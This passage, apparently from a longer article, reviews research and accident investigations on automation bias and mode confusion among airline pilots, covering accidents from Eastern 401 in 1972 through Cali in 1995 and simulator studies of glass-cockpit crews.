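# Automation Bias Among Flight Crews: What Cockpit Studies Found, from the First Glass Cockpits to 2026

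## What cockpit automation does and what pilots are asked to watch

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's message, or on the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing other information. Researchers first studied it closely in airline pilots, because computers took over much of the flying and fault-finding in airliners before they took over similar work in most other workplaces. A crew with this bias may shut down a healthy engine because a message was wrong, or fly on with a fault because no message appeared.

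### An ordinary flight

In a glass cockpit, the main instruments are computer screens tied to a flight management system (FMS), the computer that stores the route and can steer the aircraft along it. At the gate, one pilot types in the route, or the airline uploads it, and the other pilot checks the entries. The FMS then calculates a path, with speeds and altitudes along the way and a point at which the descent should begin. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group of US regulators, industry and researchers, describes how pilots navigated in older jets such as the Boeing 727. They tuned a radio to one ground station at a time, listened to confirm that they had the right one, and set the bearing they wanted to follow. Now the crew enters the route in advance, the aircraft finds its position from satellites or its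 own inertial sensors, and a moving map shows the result.

Soon after take-off, a pilot engages the autopilot, which moves the control surfaces. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. Both hold targets, such as a heading, an altitude or a speed. The FMS can supply the targets, or a pilot can set them by turning a knob, for example when a controller assigns a new altitude. The rule that the autopilot or autothrottle is currently following is its mode. Some modes change without any action by the pilots, as when a climb ends and the autopilot switches to holding altitude, so pilots cannot rely on remembering which button they last pressed. They have to read the flight mode annunciator (FMA), a strip of abbreviations on the main display that shows the active modes.

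Pilots do little by hand in cruise. The crew alerting system, called EICAS on Boeing aircraft and ECAM on Airbus aircraft, monitors the engines, fuel, hydraulics and electrics and displays a message when it detects a fault. For many faults it also lists actions for the crew to carry out. These lists cannot cover every situation. In November 2010 an engine on a Qantas A380 broke apart after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilots spent much of the next hour and a half on ECAM alerts, some of which repeatedly called for the same actions. Eventually they put the list aside and determined what on the aircraft was still usable.

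Two more systems become relevant during descent: TCAS, which detects nearby aircraft, and the terrain warning system, which warns of impending collision with the ground (GPWS is the older form; TAWS, the newer one, has a terrain map). *Safety behaviours* (2019), from Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), distinguishes devices that demand action, as these two do, from devices that act in the pilot's place, such as the autopilot, and devices that remind the pilot to act, such as an altitude alerter, which sounds when the aircraft strays from the selected altitude.

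Suppose another jet is climbing towards our flight. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, the spoken words "Traffic, traffic", about 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre. If the conflict persists, a resolution advisory (RA) follows at 15 to 35 seconds. Both ranges come from US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) briefing material. An RA is an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, and crews have to respond at once. According to FAA guidance that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

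### Who flies and who watches

Airline crews divide the work by role as well as by rank. The pilot flying controls the flight path. The pilot monitoring checks it, speaks up about deviations and handles most other tasks, such as the radio. Captain and first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next. The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". A 2003 FAA circular promoted the current term because, according to the training committee ACT ARC, it makes more sense to describe pilots by what they are doing.

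Even after the change of name, both pilots are responsible for monitoring the flight path at all times, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022). The pilot flying keeps that role while the autopilot has control, and should hand over the aircraft before doing anything distracting. The FAA also wants pilots to read the FMA after every change they select on the autopilot's control panel and after any distraction. Some airlines have asked crews to call out every mode change aloud. The FAA reports that this works well until the workload rises, when crews sometimes drop the callouts.

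Monitoring in this sense means comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, not just watching the screens. The pilot therefore needs an expectation that does not come from the automation being checked. A common rule of thumb is to allow three nautical miles for every thousand feet of descent. With 30,000 feet to lose, the crew should expect to start down about 90 miles out, and if the FMS puts the point at 50 miles, one of them should ask why. The FAA calls this comparison a reasonableness check.

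CASA describes a case from March 2009, when the first officer of an Emirates A340 at Melbourne typed 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9 into the portable computer that works out take-off speeds. Nothing malfunctioned, and the computer returned a correct speed for the weight entered, which suited a much lighter aircraft. None of the four pilots on the flight deck noticed how slowly the A340 was accelerating, and it overran the runway and struck an antenna array before it climbed away.

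When the monitoring pilot notices a problem, he or she is expected to respond in steps. If the aircraft is slightly above the approach path, the monitoring pilot says "one dot high" and the pilot flying answers "correcting." In the FAA's example, if two challenges go unanswered, the monitoring pilot takes control and abandons the approach. This requires the monitoring pilot to have attention to spare, and an airline's own rules can take it away. One company required a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when new altitude clearances and radio frequency changes were likely. It dropped the rule after realising that the announcement diverted one pilot's attention at a bad time.

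### Automation bias, its two errors, and complacency

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, defined the phenomenon by the errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental short-cut. These errors take two forms, and our flight can illustrate both.

An omission error is a failure to respond to a problem because the automation did not alert the crew to it. For example, suppose fuel begins to leak from the left wing halfway through the cruise, but a faulty sensor connection keeps the alerting system from displaying a message about the growing imbalance. Another display page shows different fuel figures for left and right, and a total below what the flight plan predicts for this waypoint. The pilots make an omission error if they take the absence of a message to mean that all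 is well and do not compare the figures.

A commission error is the opposite case: the crew follows an automated message or instruction that other available information contradicts. Later in the flight a message reports low oil pressure in the right engine. The pressure gauge reads normal, the oil temperature is steady and the quantity has not changed. The crew shuts the engine down anyway. (A false engine fire message served the same purpose in the NASA experiments of the 1990s.)

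Both definitions apply only when better information was available to the crew. A crew that follows an RA against an aircraft they cannot see has not committed a commission error just by obeying, even if the RA later proves unnecessary. Airlines and regulators often tell pilots to put TCAS and terrain warnings ahead of other sources, as Mosier and colleagues point out in their 2017 review, and in those cases the short-cut is official procedure. A pilot who accepts a correct message without checking reasons the same way as one who accepts a false message, but only the second makes a countable error. Because the automation is nearly always right, automation bias is usually hard to detect.

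Pilots also come to use an alert differently when it proves reliable. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, observed that altitude alerters and the warnings that sound when an aircraft is not set up correctly for take-off were introduced as backups, in case a pilot missed a step. After years of dependable operation, they had become the primary alert in practice. Once pilots use a backup this way, they start to treat its silence as evidence that they have done the step.

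Complacency is related to automation bias but distinct from it. It means checking an automated system less often than the system's actual reliability warrants. The crew with the faulty oil message may have scanned their instruments diligently all evening and still based their decision on that one message, which would be automation bias without complacency. Conversely, a complacent pilot may leave the autopilot unchecked for long stretches without treating any particular cue as decisive.

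Some researchers dispute the word altogether. The psychologist Neville Moray and his co-authors argued that people should monitor a system only as often as its reliability calls for, so checking a very reliable system rarely shows good judgment. On this view, a missed failure doesn't by itself prove that someone monitored poorly, because even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some failures. We would first have to establish how often the person should have looked. Mosier and colleagues find the idea reasonable but object that, with aircraft systems as reliable as today's, it would lead to almost no monitoring. The objection is a serious one, but it leaves open how often people should check. The right rate seems to depend on how much harm a missed failure would do as well as on how rare failures are.

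Some experimental evidence supports treating complacency and automation bias as separate. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compared people's performance on identical events with and without an automated aid, and traced omission errors to the presence of the aid, not to a general tendency towards complacency. However, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that both phenomena depend on similar processes of attention, and that other tasks can draw attention away from the automated one. They therefore treated the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena.

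### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about pilots and automation comes from several sources, and figures from different sources rarely measure the same thing. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group drew on most of these sources, and its account of their weaknesses is a useful guide.

Accident investigations are the most thorough source, because investigators combine recorder data, wreckage, documents and interviews, and can follow up on what they find. But the pilots are often dead, and the working group, which reviewed 26 accident reports, warned that intentions, decisions and the use of automated systems usually cannot be reconstructed with much confidence. This makes automation bias hard to identify, since a crew that trusted a silent alerting system may leave the same traces on the recorders as a crew that was distracted.

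Incident reports fill part of that gap because the pilot survived and can explain what happened. The group read 734 reports that crews and controllers had submitted voluntarily to a confidential US scheme between 2001 and 2007. The reports describe what the pilot meant to do and believed was happening, which no instrument records. But they rely on memory and on people with no training in observing themselves, and they exist only when someone decides to write one, so counting them does not give a rate.

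Airlines collect recordings of speed, altitude and other measurements from a great many routine flights, and this collection does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. These flight data can show that an aircraft descended too early, but not whether the pilots failed to check or checked and misunderstood.

In line observation, a trained observer sits behind the crew on ordinary flights and notes errors, difficulties and good work. The working group had summary results from 9,155 flights. These observations are the best evidence on normal practice, including the many times when pilots correct a problem and no one reports it. But observers can see what pilots do more easily than why they do it, crews may be more careful when someone is watching, and serious automation failures are so rare that even thousands of flights may contain very few.

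Eye-tracking equipment records where a pilot looks and for how long, usually in a simulator. It gives far better evidence than asking afterwards that a pilot never looked at the FMA, but it cannot show that a pilot who did look took anything in. Mosier and colleagues call this problem "looking-but-not-seeing", and cite pilots who fixated on the FMA without grasping that the mode had changed.

Only an experiment lets researchers decide what goes wrong and when. A part-task simulator reproduces a few cockpit duties, often on a desktop computer. It is cheap enough for large samples and tightly controlled comparisons, but many participants are students, and an hour's practice does not give them a pilot's habits or knowledge of what the instruments should read. A full-mission simulator reproduces the whole flight deck and a complete flight, with radio calls and usually a second pilot. Airline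 pilots behave there much more as they do at work, but samples are small because simulator time and professional crews are expensive.

In both kinds of simulator, an hour may include several failures that a pilot would never meet in a whole career, which affects how to read nearly every percentage in this literature. Suppose a certain false alert occurs once in 100,000 flight hours. A pilot who flies 18,000 hours over a career has about a one in six chance of seeing it. In the experiment every participant sees it, perhaps 40 minutes after another fault. Pilots know this and arrive expecting trouble, which could make them more suspicious of the automation than they would be on a quiet flight. They also know that nobody will die, which could make them quicker to act on a doubtful message. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between experiments. A simulator result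 gives the share of crews who make an error once the failure has occurred. If half of them follow a false alert, that does not show how often crews do so on real flights.

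## The first accidents and warnings about monitoring, 1972 to 1989

In 1973, US accident investigators wrote about crews' overreliance on automation after the crash of an airliner that had been in service for four months. Researchers began to speak of automation bias about twenty years later.

### Eastern Air Lines 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 flying from New York to Miami, lowered the landing gear and saw that the green light for a locked nose gear had not come on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, had a voice recorder and an early digital flight recorder, so its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973) covers the last eight minutes of the flight almost second by second.

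The crew broke off the approach, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the dark Everglades. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then took out the light's lens assembly and could not get it back in. A minute later the captain sent the flight engineer into a bay below the cockpit to check the gear by eye.

At about that moment the autopilot probably stopped holding altitude. On the L-1011 a pilot could cancel altitude hold by pushing on the control wheel with 15 or 20 pounds of force, depending on which of two computers was in use. The autopilot stayed on, but it now held only the aircraft's attitude, which light pressure on the wheel would change. There was no warning of the change, but a light on the panel went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from the mode displays. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned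 on the wheel as he turned to speak to the engineer.

The aircraft sank 100 feet before a small nose-up input stopped it. Then, 160 seconds before impact, someone began to pull back the throttles. The NTSB ruled out the autothrottle, partly because power dropped on one engine after another, as it does when a pilot moves the levers by hand. It concluded that one or both pilots had noticed the speed was too high and had corrected it, perhaps without looking at any other instrument. That would be reasonable for a pilot who believed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, but with altitude hold off, reducing the power made the aircraft descend.

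Both bulbs in the nose gear light had burned out. A half-second chime sounded when the aircraft was 250 feet below its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it, and the NTSB found that the crew had not heard it. An air traffic controller saw the aircraft at 900 feet on his radar display and asked how things were "comin' along out there". He did not mention the altitude because his display sometimes showed false readings for a few sweeps and the crew's reply sounded normal. Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." Of the 176 people on board, 101 died.

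This accident is an imperfect example of an omission error. The crew had almost no notice that altitude hold had disengaged, but the altitude alerter did sound, and the altimeters showed the descent throughout. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments because they were preoccupied with the light. It mentioned overreliance only in its analysis, as a general trend for crews to depend more on automatic equipment as it becomes more reliable. Pilots had testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected. The NTSB also noted that Eastern required its crews to fly in the autopilot's command modes, so they had little experience of the attitude-holding mode that the autopilot switched to that night.

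### Warnings from 1976 to 1983

In 1976 K. E. Ternhem, a captain with Scandinavian Airlines System (SAS), wrote a short paper called "The Automatic Complacency". It survives as an appendix to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Scandinavian Airlines System Flight 901* (1984), on an accident at his own airline eight years later. Ternhem thought that a good autothrottle tends to dull a pilot's awareness of speed, and that an altitude-capture device does the same for height. In one incident he listed, a crew flew straight on for five minutes past a turning point because the navigation selector was in the wrong position. Another crew lost 15 knots on an approach before noticing that the autothrottle had gone inactive. In some of his cases the pilots saw the problem but still waited. One watched the aircraft pitch down sharply at 500 feet and reacted so late that he had to pull up very low.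 That pilot needed to be readier to take over, and better scanning of the instruments would not have helped him. Ternhem advised pilots to decide beforehand what the system should do, check that it was doing it, and switch it off if they could do better.

Earl Wiener, a psychologist and pilot at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center took up the subject more broadly in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). They argued that engineers could by then automate almost any function, and that the question was whether they should. They doubted that giving a task to a machine always made the whole system safer, and thought that cockpit automation might already have gone too far. They discussed problems in the automation of control, the monitoring of complex systems, alerts and warnings, and the psychological and social effects on crews. Because designers had little guidance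 on these problems, Wiener and Curry also proposed broad guidelines for designing, using and improving control and monitoring systems.

Wiener and Curry worried about devices that work long enough to seem highly reliable and then fail in front of an operator who may not be able to cope. An autothrottle that never failed would not need watching, while pilots would expect trouble from one that failed every week and get plenty of practice in dealing with it. Making failures rarer reduces that practice, so each remaining failure can be harder to handle. The improvement may still be worthwhile because there are fewer failures, but nobody in 1980 had the numbers to work out the net effect.

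NASA also held a workshop for researchers and industry, and *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, set out the research questions that came from it. The NTSB later quoted the workshop report's point that a pilot who takes over from automation first needs time to work out what the aircraft is doing.

"Complacency" was by now a common word for what had gone wrong. NASA's confidential incident-reporting scheme had a definition, which Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, quotes: self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In 1981 Wiener asked whether the term was of any use to air safety, or whether it only gave a new name to the fact that a pilot had missed something. The definition shows why he had a point. Suppose the autopilot on Flight 401 had held 2,000 feet. The crew could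 have spent the same four minutes on the light bulb, and nobody would have called their assumption unjustified. An investigator who learns from the crash that the crew were complacent, and then offers complacency as the reason for the crash, has explained nothing. The word would do some work only if there were an independent standard for how often to check, which is also what Moray's argument requires. (Critics of accident reports made a similar objection decades later.)

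In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on her research into people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator mostly watches the automation, which is tiring, and takes over when the automation cannot handle a situation, which requires skills the operator no longer practises regularly. Operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training, because their interventions are rare but crucial. If she was right, even a perfectly conscientious pilot would miss things, and telling crews to be less complacent would achieve little.

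### Scandinavian 901 and China Airlines 006

SAS Flight 901, a DC-10 from Stockholm via Oslo, landed at New York's Kennedy airport on 28 February 1984. Over the previous three days, crews had repeatedly reported that this aircraft's autothrottle held the speed 20 or 30 knots too high, and mechanics had replaced several parts. On the leg into Oslo, the captain selected a speed 50 knots lower and the autothrottle did not respond. The crew used the autothrottle again for the approach to New York, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had considered the earlier fault when deciding to use it.

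They had selected 168 knots. At about 800 feet the throttles moved forward, and the speed climbed until it was nearly 40 knots above that value. The airspeed indicators and a fast/slow pointer on each pilot's main attitude display showed this. The aircraft was also descending at 1,640 feet a minute, about twice the normal rate. SAS procedures required the captain, who was monitoring, to call for the first officer to abandon the approach if the speed was wrong at 500 feet, but he didn't. He remarked on the high speed at about 150 feet, thought about going around, and let the first officer land. The DC-10 touched down 36 knots too fast and more than halfway along the runway, and came to rest with its nose in a tidal inlet. All 177 people on board got out.

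The NTSB listed the crew's overreliance on the autothrottle as part of the probable cause, together with their disregard of speed procedures and the decision to land. It did not treat the autothrottle fault itself as a cause, because the crew could have disconnected the system at any time. The captain had known about the fault, but that was ten hours earlier, and he had more than five years of good experience with autothrottles. The accident is close to the case that had worried Wiener and Curry. It also fits the definition of automation bias better than Eastern 401 does, because both pilots had contrary information in front of them and one had specific grounds for distrusting the autothrottle.

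On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. When an aircraft has more thrust on the left than on the right, its nose swings to the right and its right wing tends to drop. A pilot would normally hold it straight with the rudder, but the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) notes that the plane's autopilot did not use the rudder. It could only hold the wings level with the control surfaces on the wings, and while it did so the captain felt nothing unusual.

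The captain had the engineer try to restart the engine, although they were 11,000 feet above the maximum altitude for a restart, and then concentrated on the falling airspeed. The first officer looked up from a radio call and saw that the aircraft was banking slightly to the right. The captain disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, and the aircraft rolled further and dived into cloud. When the horizon on their attitude displays turned vertical, the first officer thought the instruments had failed. The captain recovered only after he could see the real horizon, at about 11,000 feet. Less than three minutes had passed since the first officer asked for a lower altitude. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB listed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot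 as a contributing factor.

By the end of the decade some specialists were looking for a remedy other than telling pilots to watch harder. Lee (1989), in *Communications and Decision Making In The Glass Cockpit*, mentioned a 747 that lost cabin pressure over 40 minutes without anyone on the crew noticing, although the instruments showed the loss correctly throughout. Lee, an Australian accident investigator, favoured an "electronic cocoon" proposed by Wiener, who was then also surveying Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. Pilots would fly as they liked within set limits, with as much or as little automation as they chose, and a warning would sound, gently at first, if the aircraft went outside those limits. This would give pilots more to do, but they would also learn to assume they were safe whenever no warning sounded, as they already had with altitude alerters.

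### What the accidents left open

In its report on Flight 901, the NTSB argued that the Eastern 401 disaster would not have happened without an autopilot, because one of the crew would have had to fly the aircraft. That is probably true of Eastern 401, but it is weaker as a general claim about automation, because pilots flying without it made similar mistakes. The same report describes an Allegheny Airlines captain who flew an approach to Rochester, New York, 61 knots too fast in 1978, without the autopilot following the landing beam. His first officer omitted the required calls, as the SAS captain later did, and the jet ran off the runway.

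Each accident had other possible explanations. On Flight 401, the whole crew was preoccupied with the landing gear light. The China Airlines captain was dealing with an engine failure ten hours into the flight, shortly after two in the morning in Taipei, where he had started. According to Lee, the NTSB concluded that boredom and a disrupted body clock had not significantly affected him but that over-reliance had. Code7700's *Case Study China Airlines 006* expresses some doubt about the conclusion on jet lag. The SAS accident is the clearest case of the three, since the crew said they were not tired and the NTSB did not name distraction as a cause. Even so, the NTSB thought the missing speed calls might have contributed to the crew's poor awareness of speed, been a symptom of it, or both.

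Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incident reports from 1986 to 1992. Failure to monitor was the major problem, and the most frequent reason for it was again distraction by another task. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation as a separate reason. The two may not be separable, since a pilot may feel free to attend to a light bulb because the autopilot is on.

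Accidents also could not show whether automation was doing more harm than good. Billings found no evidence that airline flying had become less safe since highly automated aircraft arrived, and some evidence that it had become safer. Nobody investigated the many flights that ended normally, though crews presumably trusted their autopilots just as much on those flights.

The best evidence on the automation itself came from a laboratory study by Kessel and Wickens, which the NTSB cited. People either controlled a changing system by hand or monitored an autopilot that controlled it. Those who controlled it by hand detected failures faster and more accurately, which Kessel and Wickens attributed partly to what participants could feel through the controls. But the control task was simple, with no second pilot, radio or checklist. Nobody had yet tested professional crews on the same fault, under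 the same workload, with and without an automated aid.

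## Pilots surprised by flight management systems, 1989 to 1996

The crew of Eastern 401 missed a mode change on an autopilot that had few modes. Pilots of the airliners that entered service in the 1980s had many more modes to track. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) of Ohio State University counted at least five ways a crew could change altitude on a single type of aircraft.

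Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode is active or about to become active. It can last many minutes without causing harm. An automation surprise is the moment when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they expected.

### How a descent changes mode

When a Boeing 737-300 descends in vertical speed mode, the pilot sets a rate of descent, say 3,500 feet a minute, and a speed. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the rate, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed. The autothrottle column of the flight mode annunciator (FMA) shows "MCP SPD" (the speed set on the autopilot's control panel), and the pitch column shows "V/S" (vertical speed).

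If 3,500 feet a minute is too steep, the engines are soon at idle and the aircraft keeps accelerating, because the autothrottle cannot reduce thrust any further. Near the speed limit, the autopilot stops holding the selected descent rate and reverts to level change mode. The engines stay at idle, but the autopilot now controls speed by adjusting pitch. It raises the nose, which makes the descent shallower, although neither pilot has touched anything.

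The pitch column now shows "MCP SPD" instead of "V/S". The same label was on the FMA before, one column over, where it referred to the engines, so a pilot who glances at it may notice nothing odd. If the crew still believe they are descending at 3,500 feet a minute, they will reach the next waypoint too high, and they may discover the change only then.

The reversion is sensible because it keeps the aircraft from flying too fast, but the autopilot is no longer following the target the crew used to plan the descent.

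### Wiener's Boeing 757 crews

Earl Wiener, who had warned about cockpit automation in 1980, spent three years studying crews at two US airlines that had recently acquired the Boeing 757. He reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) that pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but disagreed about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage a flight.

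Wiener asked 757 pilots to rate statements about the automation, and two of the ratings started a line of research. Sarter and Woods report that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that they did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system. Wiener wrote that the questions he heard most often in glass cockpits were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

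Wiener's *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* also listed less time spent looking outside near airports, and training that was good overall but emphasized automation too much and basics too little. Air traffic control limited crews' use of the 757's features, especially vertical navigation. Late instructions from controllers are the most common reason crews have to leave a programmed descent and make a series of quick mode changes.

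The ratings were opinions about surprises that pilots had noticed, and some of those surprises may have been trivial. Other researchers got similar results, however. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, put 15 of Wiener's statements to 757 and 767 pilots at a different airline and received 562 usable replies from 2,909 questionnaires. On a scale where 3 is neutral and 5 is strong agreement, the statement about surprises averaged 3.37, slightly lower than in Wiener's study. Pilots with more hours on automated aircraft agreed with it less. They may have understood the system better, or they may have settled into a few modes they trusted.

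### What surprised the pilots

To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the 737-300 at one airline, asking for detailed descriptions of incidents. Only 135 replied, about 15%, and pilots who had incidents to describe were probably more likely to reply. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand. Lack of understanding was more common among pilots new to glass cockpits (54%) than among those who had flown one before (11%), though only 19 respondents had.

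Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that no pilot had commanded, most often the reversion from vertical speed to level change described above. Another 38 concerned the logic of vertical navigation, or VNAV, in which the autopilot follows a descent path that the FMS has calculated. Many of these pilots could not picture the path, so they could not tell whether the aircraft was flying correctly. Another 54 reports concerned typing in data, largely because the airline was running three versions of the software, which accepted different formats.

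In one incident, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller stopped them at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the FMS. At the point where the descent should have begun, VNAV was engaged but the aircraft stayed level. By the time they worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The FMS then commanded a descent of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, the speed rose to the limit, and air traffic control received an alert.

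Because survey replies come from memory, Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions. The pilots picked up the routine procedures quickly, and almost all the trouble with data formats and finding the right page came in the early sessions. In the later ones they had trouble with uncommanded mode changes, VNAV targets, and how to get out of a mode, as the line pilots in the survey had. In six of the crews, only one pilot had flown a glass cockpit before, and the other sometimes kept questions to himself because he felt he was holding up the training.

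### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods built these difficulties into one flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Twenty airline pilots flew it one at a time. Fourteen had line experience in glass cockpits, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as both the pilot monitoring and the air traffic controller. He or an observer introduced failures, changed clearances, and asked the pilot questions when the workload was low.

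Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, but the pilots did much worse in less common situations.

| What the pilot had to do or explain | Result, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Name two key FMA indications during the take-off roll | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
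| Say when go-around mode becomes available during landing | 5 knew the altitude, 15 did not |
| Leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three methods, 3 knew two, 7 mixed working methods with useless ones, 7 knew none |
| Explain how VNAV holds speed in its two kinds of descent | 9 were right about one kind, 8 about the other |
| Say what happens if the climb rate in vertical speed mode is too high | 11 could not |
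| Begin the final descent in approach mode | 8 engaged the mode without first selecting a lower altitude, and the aircraft stayed level |

Below 64 knots the autothrottle drives the throttles to take-off thrust. A pilot who aborts a take-off by pulling them back without disconnecting the autothrottle will find them moving forward again while he is trying to stop. Of the 16 pilots who did not disconnect it, three realised their omission when asked directly, and two others thought they might hold the throttles back by hand. One of the four who did disconnect it thought this was standard procedure and did not know the reason.

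At about 3,000 feet on the approach, the observer failed the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indication and the steering bars vanished from the main attitude display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice even though they were looking at that display, but Sarter and Woods did not time them. Just over half could say what the failure meant for the aircraft, and 15% knew how its effects would differ below 1,500 feet. The published percentages fit 13 pilots better than 20, so some of the 20 probably never faced this event. Missing the glideslope failure comes closest to an omission error, because the only sign of the failure was that the indications disappeared.

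Most of the other probes tested knowledge, and whether a pilot can list the FMA indications for take-off does not settle whether that pilot would notice a wrong one. Sarter and Woods also saw that pilots might not use what they knew. In their later discussion of the aborted take-off, they reported that 15% of the pilots could describe the modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge when they needed it. They also chose the events because earlier pilots had found them hard, so the scores are a poor guide to an average flight. The experiment does establish that pilots with a thousand hours in glass cockpits could fly them competently every day without understanding important parts of the system. One pilot remarked afterwards that he had never known that he did not know. If that was common, surveys like Wiener's would understate the problem.

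Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later ran a much larger test, described in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by the automation. Between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct answer, depending on the scenario.

### The Airbus A320

The A320 gave its automation more authority than the 737-300 did. Sarter and Woods used a crash at Bangalore in February 1990 to show how a pilot could change the automation's mode indirectly. In open descent, an A320 brings its engines to idle and uses pitch to hold the selected speed, regardless of altitude limits programmed along the route. A pilot could select this mode deliberately by setting a lower altitude and pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was already levelling off at one altitude, dialling in a lower one was enough to engage it.

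On their account, this happened to the Indian Airlines crew, who did not realise that they were within 200 feet of the previous target. They had no reason to expect a mode change and so no particular reason to check the FMA. They discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain enough power. The crew of Asiana 214 at San Francisco in 2013 also believed the automation was controlling their speed.

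Sarter and Woods then collected reports of surprises from A320 pilots and ran a full-mission simulator study of the A320. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (2000), they concluded that poor mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem". Mode errors and surprises still occurred on the newer aircraft, and pilots seemed to have more occasions to intervene late or not at all. Pilots of the 737-300 typically got into trouble by giving a wrong instruction, but A320 pilots could also get into trouble by giving none while the automation continued doing something they had not intended.

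### Strasbourg, Nagoya and Cali

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg crashed into Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The approach called for a descent angle of about 3.3 degrees, which at that speed meant losing less than 1,000 feet a minute, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute. A320 pilots used the same knob and window to set either the descent angle or the vertical speed, and a separate button to switch between the two modes. The window showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. French investigators thought the crew had most likely set the right digits in the wrong mode, but they could not prove it.

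On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300-600 was flying an approach to Nagoya by hand when he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which commands a climb. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it. He failed to, and the crew then engaged the autopilot. The first officer pushed forward on the control column to keep descending, while the autopilot moved the adjustable tailplane nose-up to climb. On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode. When the autopilot disengaged, the tailplane was still near its nose-up limit. The captain took over and eventually tried to climb away, but with high thrust the nose rose steeply, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. Airbus had already offered a modification that would have let a firm push on the column disconnect the autopilot, but the airline had not yet installed it.

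On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending at night through a valley towards Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted a late offer of a different runway and decided to fly directly to Rozo, a radio beacon near it. Their chart gave the beacon's identifier as R. One of the pilots typed R into the FMS, which returned a list of beacons, and selected the first, which was Romeo, near Bogotá, more than 100 miles away. Rozo was in the database only under its full name. The autopilot turned the aircraft left, towards the mountains. The pilots noticed the turn after about a minute, so Flight Safety Foundation (2010) is only partly right to attribute the crash to a crew that "did not notice the aircraft's automation activity". They steered back towards Cali, but they were still descending and hit a ridge that was now in the way. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died.

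Of the three accidents, only Cali fits the definition of automation bias well. The pilots accepted a waypoint from the computer's list, and the map display, the listed coordinates and the direction of the turn all contradicted it. American's procedures required them to check a new waypoint before sending the aircraft to it, but they did not. At Strasbourg the crew probably misjudged what they had told the automation to do, although they then failed to check the result on their other instruments. At Nagoya the first officer was working against the autopilot rather than deferring to it.

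### Design or diligence

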